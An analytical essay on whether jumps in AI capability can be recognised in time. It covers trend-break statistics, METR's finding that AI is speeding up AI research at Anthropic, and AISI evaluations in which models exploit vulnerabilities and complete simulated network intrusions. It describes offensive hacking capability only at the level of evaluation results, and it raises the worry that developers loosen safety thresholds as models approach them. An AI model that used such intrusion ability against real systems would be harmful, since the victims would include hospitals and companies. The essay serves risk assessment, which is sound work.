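The "loss avoided" has to mean the loss avoided by acting now instead of later. With 20 months of slack, the hospitals can wait two months for better evidence and lose nothing, so they should wait even if they are 90% sure. If they are already 4.4 months short, the same wait increases the shortfall to 6.4 months.

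OpenAI acted on this kind of doubt in August 2026, when it said it "cannot rule out" that an unreleased model, Astra, had reached the Critical level. It tightened security and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet the new requirements. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that the model did meet the definition of Critical. If further tests had suggested otherwise, the company could have resumed the paused work after a few weeks.

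The rule is easy to abuse, because anyone who imagines a large enough loss can justify almost any measure at almost any probability. For example, a 0.1% chance of a trillion-dollar disaster seems to support spending a billion dollars. The rule should count only the part of the loss that the measure would prevent, and weigh it against both the measure's cost and any harm it does. A ban that attackers can evade would prevent very little of the loss, even if the disaster would be terrible.

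### Slow institutions

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the pace of AI's effects on society will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on how fast capabilities improve. AI may well speed up drug discovery, for example, but clinical trials will still take years unless regulators and researchers find ways to shorten them. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, that powerful technologies spread slowly. Factories took decades to gain much from electricity because their owners had to redesign the buildings and the work around it.

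If attackers face similar delays, the slack calculation is too pessimistic. Criminals who download a model at level 172 still have to set it up, choose targets and turn break-ins into money. If that takes them six months, the shortfall of 4.4 months becomes a surplus of 1.6 months.

But hospitals are organisations too, with fixed budgets, long contracts and machines they can't switch off. By the same argument, they also need longer to prepare, so the outcome depends on whether they or the attackers change faster. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports one critic's view that a ransomware crew can change tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. That seems right for small gangs, which have no procurement rules. A model that met the Critical definition would also do much of the work that now slows human attackers. Kapoor and colleagues'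 argument is therefore more reassuring about AI's effects on medicine or employment than about hacking.

They disagree with Toner less than this may suggest. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks, and want it to become central. Their position is harder to reconcile with an emergency response to every jump. A related essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute argues that extraordinary government measures need stronger justification because they are so costly. Nuclear nonproliferation required an international inspectorate, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and military confrontation. It was partly enforceable because weapons need enriched uranium, and AI has no equally convenient bottleneck. Under the rule for acting under doubt, a similar programme for AI would have an enormous cost and might prevent only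 part of the loss.

### False alarms and moving thresholds

Even a precaution inside one company can be expensive. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. That may be worthwhile to contain a dangerous model, but it has very little benefit after a false alarm. Rushed repairs can also break working systems, and restrictions on a model can take it away from defenders who would have used it well.

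Frequent false alarms can also lead people to ignore later warnings. If hospitals correctly act on a 20% probability, about four alarms in five will be false. Even if each decision was right, a director who has paid for precautions after four false alarms may ignore the fifth alarm. This is a reason to take cheap precautions routinely and save public warnings for stronger evidence.

A badly placed threshold can do as much damage as a misjudged jump. Suppose the hospitals' software becomes unsafe at 167 rather than 172. At 1.25 points a month, the hospitals have four months less than they thought, so their apparent slack of 2.6 months is really a shortfall of 1.4. If the threshold is set too low, ordinary models keep setting off false alarms. OpenAI's definition avoids false precision about scores, but words such as "many" and "hardened" leave room for judgement, and the company applies them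 to its own products.

Developers can also move a threshold or weaken the requirements it triggers. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, although OpenAI promised to confirm first that the risks had changed and to announce the adjustment publicly. One company's jump could therefore lead another to loosen its precautions just when defenders have the least time to spare. By August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting the framework again, after Astra had come close to the Critical level. It had good reason to, since it wrote the original rules in 2023, before any model had such abilities. It also went on to rate Astra Critical anyway. But a developer that changes its thresholds as its model approaches them has a commercial interest in the result. It could reduce suspicion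 by publishing the old and new definitions together and rating the model under both.

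## Whether a change of trend can be recognised in time

Hospitals that need 15 months to prepare can't wait for results from later models before deciding whether AI progress has sped up. Researchers have applied a standard statistical method for detecting a change of pace to AI data, and measured how quickly it detects one and how often it gives a false alarm.

### Fitting a line with one bend

The usual method replaces the straight trend line with one that may bend once:

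score = a + b × t + c × max(0, t − T)

Here t is the date and T is the breakpoint, the date when the slope changes. The last term is zero before T, so the line rises by b points a year until then and by b + c points a year afterwards. The speed-up is the later slope divided by the earlier one, (b + c) / b.

If analysts knew T, they could find a, b and c by least squares, choosing the values that minimise the sum of the squared gaps between the line and the actual scores. Since they don't know T, a computer tries thousands of dates and keeps the one with the smallest sum. Epoch AI started with 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, but fitted the line only to the 17 that had set a record. The best of 5,000 candidate dates was 8 April 2024, which gave the rise from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year mentioned earlier, a ratio of 1.85.

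A bent line always fits at least as well as a straight one because it has two more adjustable parameters, so analysts use criteria that penalise each extra parameter. Both criteria that Epoch AI used still favoured the bent line, by about 13.5 to one and 5.7 to one. But when Epoch AI resampled its data, the 90% intervals ran from 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold for the speed-up and from March 2023 to August 2024 for its date. The analysis is therefore good evidence that progress sped up, but it leaves the date and size of the change uncertain.

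The method also handles jumps badly. The two parts of the line have to meet at the breakpoint, so the line cannot step upwards, and a level shift looks like a burst of faster progress. On the invented index that rises by 15 points a year, for example, a new record might arrive three months after the last one and land 8 points above the trend, with progress then continuing at the old rate. The table shows the speed-up an analyst would calculate by drawing a straight line from the last record before the jump to the newest one.

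| Time since the last record before the jump | Apparent speed-up after a level shift | Apparent speed-up if the rate really doubled |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| 15 months | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| 27 months | 1.2 | 2.0 |

The level shift looks more dramatic than a true doubling at first, but its ratio shrinks as later models arrive, while the ratio for a real slope change holds steady.

### Fast detection, frequent false alarms

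Ho and colleagues tested the method on simulated histories of AI progress, in which progress became two, four or eight times as fast at a date they chose. A typical history had 30 benchmarks and 600 models spread over ten years, and each model took a random quarter of the benchmarks. The researchers estimated each model's capability from the scores alone, fitted the bent line to the frontier, and recorded an acceleration if the ratio of the slopes passed a set threshold.

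With moderate noise, a doubled rate was detected within two to three months when all models sped up. Noise had the largest effect on detection time, and raising it from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection about four times slower on average. Detection was 27% faster when every model accelerated than when only a quarter of them did. The size of the acceleration made surprisingly little difference.

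The researchers also generated histories with no acceleration. The method wrongly detected an acceleration in 38% of them on average, and in between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the period observed.

Part of the reason is that an index rises little in a few months compared with the error in a single score. An index rising by 15 points a year gains 3.75 points in a quarter. If the newest score could easily be three points too high or too low, which is about the size of Epoch AI's 90% intervals, the measured gain could be anything from 0.75 to 6.75 points, equivalent to 3 to 27 points a year. After a full year, the same error leaves a range of only 12 to 18 points. Searching for the best breakpoint adds to the problem, because the search can select a stretch that looks steep by chance.

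An alarm this unreliable can still be useful. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a real doubling in some period, and the method would detect nine in ten doublings. In 1,000 such periods, it would correctly flag 90 of the 100 doublings and wrongly flag 342 of the other 900 periods, so an alarm would be right about 21% of the time. It would be right 42% of the time with the lowest false-alarm rate in the simulations, and 16% with the highest. In the earlier example, a security programme needed a probability above 20% to be justified if hospitals could cancel it, and above 60% if they couldn't. A typical alarm would just about justify the first kind of programme, but not the second.

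Ho and colleagues call the method ad hoc and recommend using it to flag possible accelerations for further study. Two to three months is also probably optimistic for real data. The general index had 13 record-setting reasoning models between September 2024 and June 2026, about one every seven weeks, so three months would typically add only one or two points to the frontier.

### Would anyone have noticed in 2024?

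When Ho and colleagues ran the method on real models, it placed a break in April 2024. The slope rose from 0.352 to 0.689 a year on the scale they used before Epoch AI converted it to the present index. The ratio of 1.95 is just under the threshold of 2 they had set for detecting an acceleration, so they would not have detected the best-documented one in recent AI progress.

METR's time horizons also suggested an acceleration. Its researchers had noted that the doubling time might have fallen from seven months to four during 2024, which would be a 75% speed-up. Epoch AI later fitted a bent line to METR's data and found a smaller speed-up of 40%, starting in October 2024. The sources agree that progress accelerated, but disagree about when and by how much.

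The faster trend took a long time to establish. METR's first time-horizon paper, in March 2025, mentioned a possible acceleration, but according to *METR time horizons now 10x year*, this rested on only six data points. Ho and colleagues and Epoch AI published their analyses around the end of 2025, and METR's revised estimates confirmed the faster trend in January 2026. Forecasters had a tentative warning about a year after the trend changed and good evidence after nearly two years.

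The cause of the acceleration is harder to establish than the acceleration itself. Reasoning models could be the cause, even though OpenAI released the first ones on 12 September 2024, five months after the best-fitting breakpoint and a few weeks after the end of Epoch AI's 90% interval for it. They seem to have brought a sudden jump, and the fitted line can bend but not jump, so it could place the breakpoint too early. In Epoch AI's figures from September 2026, which give reasoning and non-reasoning models separate trend lines, the reasoning line starts at 137.3 on the day of that first release, when the non-reasoning line was at about 132.6. The gap of 4.7 points equals almost nine months of progress at the slower rate.

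The two lines cross in about February 2024 when extended backwards. A single continuous line must therefore start bending months before the reasoning models arrive to meet them. This answers the objection about dates, but it doesn't prove that reasoning was the cause. Companies were also giving models more computing power to answer each question and making heavier use of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful answers. On these figures, 2024 brought both a level shift and a slope change, so a forecaster who insisted on choosing between them would have missed one.

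### Eight possible curves

A line with one bend is only one way to describe faster progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight curves on four measures: the general index, METR's time horizons, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning tasks.

| Curve | What it assumes about the pace of progress |
|---|---|
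| Single straight line | Constant |
| Reasoning split | One constant pace for reasoning models and another for the rest |
| Line with at most one bend | One sudden change, if the data justify it |
| Log-augmented line | Rises, but more and more slowly |
| Quadratic | Rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | Rises as a power of the time elapsed |
| Exponential | Rises by the same percentage each year |
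| Hyperbola | Becomes infinite on a particular date |

To choose between the curves, Epoch AI fitted each one to the early results, predicted the later ones, then added one more result to the fit and repeated the process. It scored the curves mainly by their typical error over the following six months. This is fairer than comparing how well they fit all the data, because a flexible curve can match the past closely and still predict badly. Epoch AI then removed single results or blocks of days to check whether the same curve still performed best.

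Splitting reasoning models from other models gave the best predictions on three of the four measures. Reasoning models showed a one-off jump followed by progress two to three times as fast as that of other models. Several other accelerating curves also predicted well, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate. On WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best. Models get only five attempts and no outside tools on that test, conditions that recent training has not focused on. It also had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, too few to show a break clearly.

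The exception suggests that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check. The other three measures consist largely of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers automatically and companies can therefore train models by reinforcement learning.

The winning curve also benefited from hindsight. By April 2026 everybody knew that reasoning models had mattered, so it was natural to give them a separate trend line. Nobody comparing curves in August 2024 would have known to include that option. The report therefore helps explain the 2024 acceleration, but it is much less useful for judging how soon anyone could have spotted it.

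### The possibility of a plateau

All eight of Epoch AI's curves keep rising at least as fast as a straight line. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that an S-curve, which grows fastest at its inflection point and then levels off, fits METR's data just as plausibly. Using 15 frontier models released up to November 2025, they dated the inflection to 6 June 2025, which would mean the fastest growth was already over.

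The S-curve fitted the horizons much more closely than METR's exponential, with a mean squared error of 27 compared with 340. The paper acknowledges that this comparison isn't fair. METR fitted its curve to the logarithm of the horizon, so missing by a factor of two counts equally at one minute and at two hours. The paper fitted the S-curve to plain minutes, where only the errors on recent models matter much.

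Later models provide a better test of the simple S-curve, and their estimated horizons had passed its ceiling by about the time the paper appeared. A curve of this kind levels off at twice its height at the inflection point. The best models around the inflection point, in June 2025, had horizons of roughly 100 minutes, which implies a ceiling of a little over 200. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, was already 289 minutes on the same version of its tests, although the uncertainty was very large. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released four days before the date on the paper, reached 719 minutes on the revised tests.

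Ge and colleagues also offered a version in which a model's horizon is the product of its basic ability and a boost from reasoning, each following its own S-curve. In this version, basic ability passed its inflection point in November 2024, and reasoning was due to reach its own in June 2026. The forecasts were much the same as those from METR's exponential until about July 2026, then levelled off.

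Progress did not level off. The highest score on Epoch AI's index rose by more than 11 points between June and November 2026. Later in November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported that the abilities most relevant to AI research were improving quickly and becoming harder to measure. The index and these abilities are not the same as the time horizon, but it would be very odd for the time horizon to plateau while they improved rapidly.

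The failed forecast does not refute the paper's main idea. The paper was meant to show that exponential forecasts are fragile, not to provide a rigorous forecast. A series of S-curves, each from a different breakthrough, can look like steady exponential growth until the last one flattens. If AI progress works like this, the trend will continue as long as new breakthroughs arrive, and no one will be able to tell from the trend line when they are about to stop.

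### Mythos Preview against two trend lines

When Anthropic assessed Mythos Preview's general ability in April 2026, it calculated the change of slope on AECI using several possible breakpoints. Depending on the breakpoint, the later slope was between 1.86 and 4.28 times the earlier one. A very high score at the end of a series should produce a wide range like this, because the jump makes up more of the final segment when the breakpoint is closer to that score.

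Mythos Preview's distance from the line is easier to interpret. It was 5.8 AECI points above a line rising by 13.6 points a year, which put it about five months ahead. Claude Opus 4.7, the less capable model that followed, was 1.0 point above the line, less than a month ahead.

Compared with models from every developer, most of Mythos Preview's lead disappears, leaving about one month in the outside estimate from *How good is Mythos?* Epoch AI's figures show why. In February, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 155.0 on the general index, when the trend line for all companies was at 157.1. The outside estimate for Mythos Preview two months later was 160.35, a gain of about 5.4 points:

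- 2.2 points brought Anthropic level with the industry's trend line.
- 2.4 points were the ordinary progress expected over two months.
- 0.8 points put Mythos Preview ahead of the line.

The first of these gains counts as part of the jump when compared with Anthropic's own history, but only as catching up when compared with the whole industry. Mythos Preview gained about 8 points over Opus 4.6 on Anthropic's index, so if points on the two scales are comparable, the choice of tests accounts for another two or three points.

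Anthropic's own trend line is the right one for judging whether its research had sped up, and the industry's is better for predicting when some AI model will reach a dangerous level. But Anthropic's line can give early warning of a change in the industry's. A company that improves faster than its rivals has no effect on the frontier while it is behind them. Once it takes the lead, the industry's line rises at that company's faster pace, even if no company has changed speed.

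Company revenues show the same effect. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that the frontier companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. Most of this apparent acceleration came from Anthropic becoming a larger share of the total, because it had been growing about tenfold a year while OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold. The total would keep accelerating only until Anthropic dominated it, and after that its growth would depend on whether Anthropic could maintain its own pace.

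The jump might also have come from training a larger class of model, as the leaked information mentioned earlier suggests. A company can train a much larger model once and gain several months on its trend, but it can't repeat that step every few months unless its computing power grows just as fast. If so, later progress should have returned to near the old rate.

### From April to November 2026

For several months, the industry's results supported people who trusted the trend. The table compares the record on the general index with the line that Epoch AI fitted to reasoning models released up to June.

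| Date in 2026 | Record | Trend line | Months ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 April, GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 160.1 | 1.3 |
| 9 June, Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 162.0 | 0.4 |
| 1 September, no newer record | 162.5 | 165.2 | −2.3 |
| 9 November, Claude Fable 5.2 | 174 | 167.9 | 5.2 |

By September the record was more than two months behind the trend line. A forecaster could reasonably have asked whether progress was slowing, and anyone who had announced a new trend in April would have looked wrong. In October, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 both scored 166, behind two models tied for first (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Claude Fable 5.2 then scored 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*), and in November the April announcement would have looked right.

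The November score is at the very top of the 90% range that Epoch AI had projected for that date. Barry's *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* describes a change in how Epoch AI calculates the index, so new scores may not line up exactly with the September trend line. But Epoch AI also says that 174 is above the earlier trend for reasoning models.

The implied pace depends on the starting point. Measured from June, the record rose at about 27 points a year, nearly twice the old rate. Measured from December 2025, when the record was almost exactly on the line, it rose at about 21 points a year, or 1.5 times the old rate. A single gain of six points at any time during those eleven months would also produce the second figure. The index alone is therefore not enough to distinguish a level shift from a slope change.

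METR's time horizons don't settle whether a change of trend can be recognised in time, because they have a practical upper limit. To estimate a model's horizon, testers need enough tasks that it fails. As models improve, fewer such tasks remain, and the estimate depends on a handful of very long ones. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from 1.8 to 20 hours, a range of about three and a half doublings, or roughly a year of progress at the recent pace. In January 2026 METR went from 14 to 31 tasks that take a person at least eight hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. The added tasks help, but a set of tasks can't measure horizons much longer than its longest task.

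### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most direct evidence came from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which drew on eleven weeks of work with Anthropic's internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people and held around 15 interviews with Anthropic staff. METR took no payment, but Anthropic provided free use of its models.

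It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though a figure near 1.3 or 3 would not have been surprising. AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the baseline period, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. This increase is more striking because the baseline begins at about the time of the 2024 acceleration.

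A level shift alone could not easily produce this result. If Anthropic's index had kept rising by 13.6 points a year and permanently gained an extra 5.8 in April with Mythos Preview, it would have risen by 19.4 points over the year from October 2025. That is 1.4 times the old rate, and a fitted line might give nearly 1.5, which is barely at the bottom of METR's interval. If the slope had instead risen to 1.9 times the old rate in October, Anthropic's best model would have been about six points above the old line by early April, almost exactly where Mythos Preview was. However, Opus 4.6 should then have been about four points above the line in February, and it was roughly on it.

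The probable cause of the acceleration also suggests a change in slope rather than a single jump. Bot Mutiny reports METR's guess that AI assistance with research accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and that other factors had probably influenced the speed-up in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. Unlike a larger training run, which gives a company one gain, better research tools keep helping month after month, and each new model may improve them further.

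The matter isn't settled. Other reasonable ways of analysing the same data gave speed-ups from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers reduced the estimate to 1.4. METR suggested that this gap might exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models, which would make the comparison misleading. Outsiders can't easily judge between these explanations, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. Even the people who saw that evidence were very uncertain how to interpret it.

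### A threshold at twice the old speed

The difference between 1.9 and 2 matters because Anthropic has a capability threshold at 2. Its safety policy requires it to recognise "dramatic acceleration" when overall progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is plausibly the cause. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had already crossed this threshold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Anthropic had told investors that it "may imminently meet" the definition.

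In August the company had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version of the same document. The 2024 acceleration had also fallen just short of two, at 1.95. No existing method can distinguish 1.97 from 2.03, so a rule that depends on the difference leaves the decision to whoever chooses the data and the breakpoint. A company could reduce this problem by acting at a lower estimate, or when the probability of having passed two exceeds a stated threshold.

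Recognition was not quick even with inside access. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR published that view on 5 November, almost four months later. Its estimate of the change of slope appeared about 13 months after the change seems to have begun. Open-weight models have trailed the frontier in hacking by roughly four to seven months, so attackers could already have the capability by the time defenders received that kind of confirmation.

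Some readers of METR's report expect the pace of progress to much more than double. If AI speeds up AI research, and the resulting models speed it up again, progress could keep accelerating. Cotra calculates that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, draws a similar conclusion. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But one year of faster progress is too little evidence to tell whether the acceleration will compound, when even the average speedup could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. A steady pace at twice the old rate would fit the published figures equally well.

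As of December 2026, a slope change fits Anthropic's models better than a level shift. For the industry's frontier, the two fit closer to equally well, since most of the evidence for a faster trend is one very high score in November. Scores over the next few months should show which is right. Epoch AI's old trend line will reach about 177 by the end of June 2027. If Claude Fable 5.2 was a level shift, the record should be near 183 by then. If progress continues at 1.5 times the old rate, the record should be near 188, and at twice the old rate, near 192.

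## How far AI hacking ability jumped in 2026

A smooth index of general ability can hide a jump in one skill, so the best evidence about hacking comes from tests of hacking itself. The trend on those tests was already shifting before any model jumped above it. Between November 2025 and February 2026, AISI cut its estimate of the doubling time for the hacking time horizon from 8 months to 4.7, which raises yearly growth from 2.8-fold to 5.9-fold. The later estimate covers the period since reasoning models arrived in late 2024. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released 16 days apart in April, then scored well above both trends. In May, AISI could not tell whether they were an isolated break or the start of a faster trend.

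The February estimate was based on few models, but leaving out any one of them still gave a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI calculated from METR's results that horizons for software tasks had been doubling every 4.2 months, or every 4.0 with Mythos Preview included. In June 2025 the researcher Peters had used five benchmarks and found a doubling time of about five months for hacking.

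These sources agree much more closely on how fast the horizon grew than on how long it was. Peters put the best models' horizon at six minutes at a 50% success rate. AISI's figure for Claude Sonnet 4.5, three months later, was 16 minutes at an 80% success rate, which is harder to reach. Three months of progress at Peters' rate would multiply a horizon by only 1.5, so most of the difference must come from the tasks and how each project ran them. Peters gave each model one attempt per task and relied heavily on AI to estimate how long the tasks would take people.

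### Running out of hard tasks

AISI's time horizons soon reached the same practical limit as METR's. Only six of AISI's tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and on the sixth after AISI raised its token limit.

Six tasks are too few to estimate a horizon precisely. A model that can do 80% of all hacking tasks of roughly their length has, by definition, a horizon of roughly that length. It would have a 26% chance (0.8⁶) of solving six such tasks picked at random. A model with a horizon ten times as long would almost always solve them, so solving all six can't distinguish the two. Even a model that could do 60% of such tasks would solve all six about 5% of the time. Repeated attempts don't help much, because they only add evidence about the same six tasks.

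AISI also allowed only 2.5 million tokens per task, compared with up to 100 million on its cyber ranges. Without this cap, models succeeded so often that AISI could not calculate horizons. The cap keeps new results comparable with old ones, but recent models gain the most from a larger budget, so it probably understates their lead over earlier models. The human times are uncertain too, because AISI timed people on only a little over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. It had few timings for the six longest tasks.

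The time horizons are therefore good evidence that both models were above the trend, but they give no reliable number of months.

### Three weeks or seven months

Two other analyses did give a number for Mythos Preview, but they differed on which April model was further ahead and by how much.

| | *How good is Mythos?*, May | Epoch AI, June |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's lead | 0.75 months | 7 months |
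| Uncertainty | 90th percentile 2.6 months | 90% interval 3 to 13 months |
| GPT-5.5's lead | 1.36 months | 3 months |
| Uncertainty | 90th percentile 4.8 months | 90% interval 1 to 5 months |
| How it combined the tests | Median of the leads on separate tests | One index, the Cyber-ECI |

Much of the disagreement arises because two versions of Mythos Preview share one name. Some testers had an early checkpoint, while Anthropic gave its partners a much stronger version on 7 April. The AISI and Microsoft results in the May essay came from the early checkpoint. Epoch AI found that checkpoint very close to GPT-5.5 in hacking ability, which is a lead of about three months on Epoch's trend line. By that measure, the difference between checkpoints explains somewhat more than half of the gap between the two estimates, and the choice of tests and the way of combining them explain the rest.

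The tests available in May were poor at showing a jump. *How good is Mythos?* used CyberGym as its strongest evidence against a jump. Mythos Preview scored 83.1% on it and GPT-5.5 scored 81.8%, almost exactly what the trend line predicted. In CyberGym, a model gets descriptions of 1,507 old vulnerabilities and must make the affected program crash, which is far short of taking control of it. Epoch AI found that about 5% of the descriptions were too vague to work from, and it suspects that the benchmark is essentially saturated even after allowing for them. Mythos Preview was also on trend on Microsoft's CTI-REALM, but that benchmark tests how well models write rules for detecting attacks, so it is odd evidence about whether a model has become a better attacker.

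Taking the median hides large leads on a few tests. If a model is 0, 0, 1, 8 and 10 months ahead on five tests, its median lead is one month and its average lead is 3.8. The median is the safer choice if the 8 and the 10 are probably flukes, but the wrong one if the zeros come from tests that can no longer measure improvement. The essay called the pooled figure a sanity check and warned that it depended on statistical assumptions that might not hold.

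By June, Epoch AI could use two newer benchmarks on which models were still far from the maximum score. ExploitBench covers 41 vulnerabilities in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and gives partial credit for each of 16 capabilities that an exploit achieves. ExploitGym has 898 vulnerabilities from V8, the Linux kernel and ordinary programs, and gives credit only for full success. Mythos Preview's lead came largely from its results on these two benchmarks, on AISI's cyber ranges and on a set of financial contracts that run as computer code.

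Epoch AI's estimate also has weaknesses. Epoch AI had to read some scores off published graphs and guess how many ExploitGym tasks were solvable. The benchmark's designers thought 60% to 70% were, so Epoch AI treated 65% as a perfect score, though any ceiling from 50% upwards gave similar results. New benchmarks also tend to separate the latest models well, which can stretch the top of the scale. Given these uncertainties, the wide interval of 3 to 13 months is appropriate. The estimate mainly covers one skill, but it is still the better of the two for the model that Anthropic actually gave its partners, because the essay's estimate comes mostly from testing a weaker checkpoint on benchmarks where scores had little room to rise.

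### Writing exploits and finding vulnerabilities

Most of the benchmarks in the Cyber-ECI measure how well a model develops exploits. Anthropic's own tests also suggest a jump in this ability. Earlier models could rarely produce an exploit that runs an attacker's code, but Mythos Preview often could, even with minimal information about the vulnerability.

Anthropic had also claimed a leap in finding vulnerabilities, which is much harder to check. In June, Epoch AI knew of no unsaturated public benchmark for finding weaknesses in source code, so it counted discoveries. It looked at 21 notable organisations that had used Mythos Preview on their own software through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defenders. Their recorded vulnerabilities of high or critical severity were 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May.

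Greater spending, rather than a better model, could explain the graph's spike in discoveries. Project Glasswing offered up to $100 million in free model use, and OpenAI was funding its own programme. Discoveries rose by 262%, to 3.6 times their previous level. If finding a vulnerability cost the same as in 2025, spending 3.6 times as much on the search would have produced the same rise. There is also some evidence that older models could have found many of the same flaws. AISLE, a security start-up, reported that even some small open models recognised several of the vulnerabilities that Anthropic had showcased, although recognising a flaw may be much easier than finding it in a large program.

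Mythos Preview found far less in curl, a widely used tool for transferring data. It identified one low-severity vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw "no evidence" that it was better at finding problems than earlier tools. Curl's code is among the most heavily audited in the world. Several AI scanners had already searched it, and Epoch AI infers that they had found everything Mythos Preview would otherwise have caught.

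That is probably right, but curl has the same problem as a saturated benchmark. If earlier searches had left only one or two vulnerabilities in the code, a brilliant model and a good one would both find almost nothing. The result shows that older tools were good enough for curl, but not that they would have done as well on the messier software most organisations use.

Epoch AI thinks that Mythos Preview's advantage in finding vulnerabilities came mostly from raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws were serious. A model that can write an exploit can use it to check that a suspected weakness is real. Raising the share of correct reports from 20% to 80% would let a team that checks 100 reports a month confirm 80 vulnerabilities instead of 20, even if the model were no better at noticing suspicious code.

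### Twenty-eight steps out of 32

Mythos Preview's best-known result came from The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a small company network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it, according to The Decoder. The attacker starts with access to the network, nobody defends it, and setting off an alarm carries no penalty.

No model had finished before April, although Claude Opus 4.6 once completed 28 steps. The table shows how the results changed after that.

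| Model | Average steps on The Last Ones | Completed The Last Ones | Completed Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, early checkpoint | 22 | 3 of 10 | None |
| GPT-5.5 | About 22 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | – | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

Cooling Tower is AISI's harder range from the same period, and the newer checkpoint was the first model to complete it.

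The early checkpoint got about 38% further than Opus 4.6 on average. As in the 20-step example, a gradual gain like this can be enough to raise the share of completed attacks from zero to three in ten. Opus 4.6 typically got only halfway, averaging 16 steps, though one unusually good run of 28 steps makes the first completion look close.

The improvement between checkpoints could be due to chance. If the two were equally capable and had nine successes between them in 20 attempts, the newer one would get six or more about 18% of the time. The newer checkpoint also completed Cooling Tower three times, which makes luck a less likely explanation. AISI concluded that its estimate of what the best models can do can change noticeably with a later version of the same model. Forecasters who plot one point for each model name will miss changes between versions.

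The success rates of three in ten and six in ten apply only to AISI's budget of 100 million tokens per attempt, because models were still improving when they reached that limit.

### A network with no planted way in

By the autumn AISI had built a much harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. Unlike The Last Ones, it has no route deliberately left for the attacker to find, and its security controls are stronger, so a model had to discover weaknesses that the designers didn't know about. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that AISI built the range with the security firm SpecterOps and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported the first results on 1 December.

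AISI tested three OpenAI models on it.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

A twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra ended early because of an unrelated technical fault. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Unlike the results on The Last Ones, these leave little room for luck. A model with a true success rate of 78% would have only a 5% chance of succeeding in all 12 runs.

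AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the range. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." The two Astra models also worked in a way AISI had not seen on its ranges before. They formed hypotheses about the network, ran experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI said the results supported OpenAI's decision to rate both models Critical.

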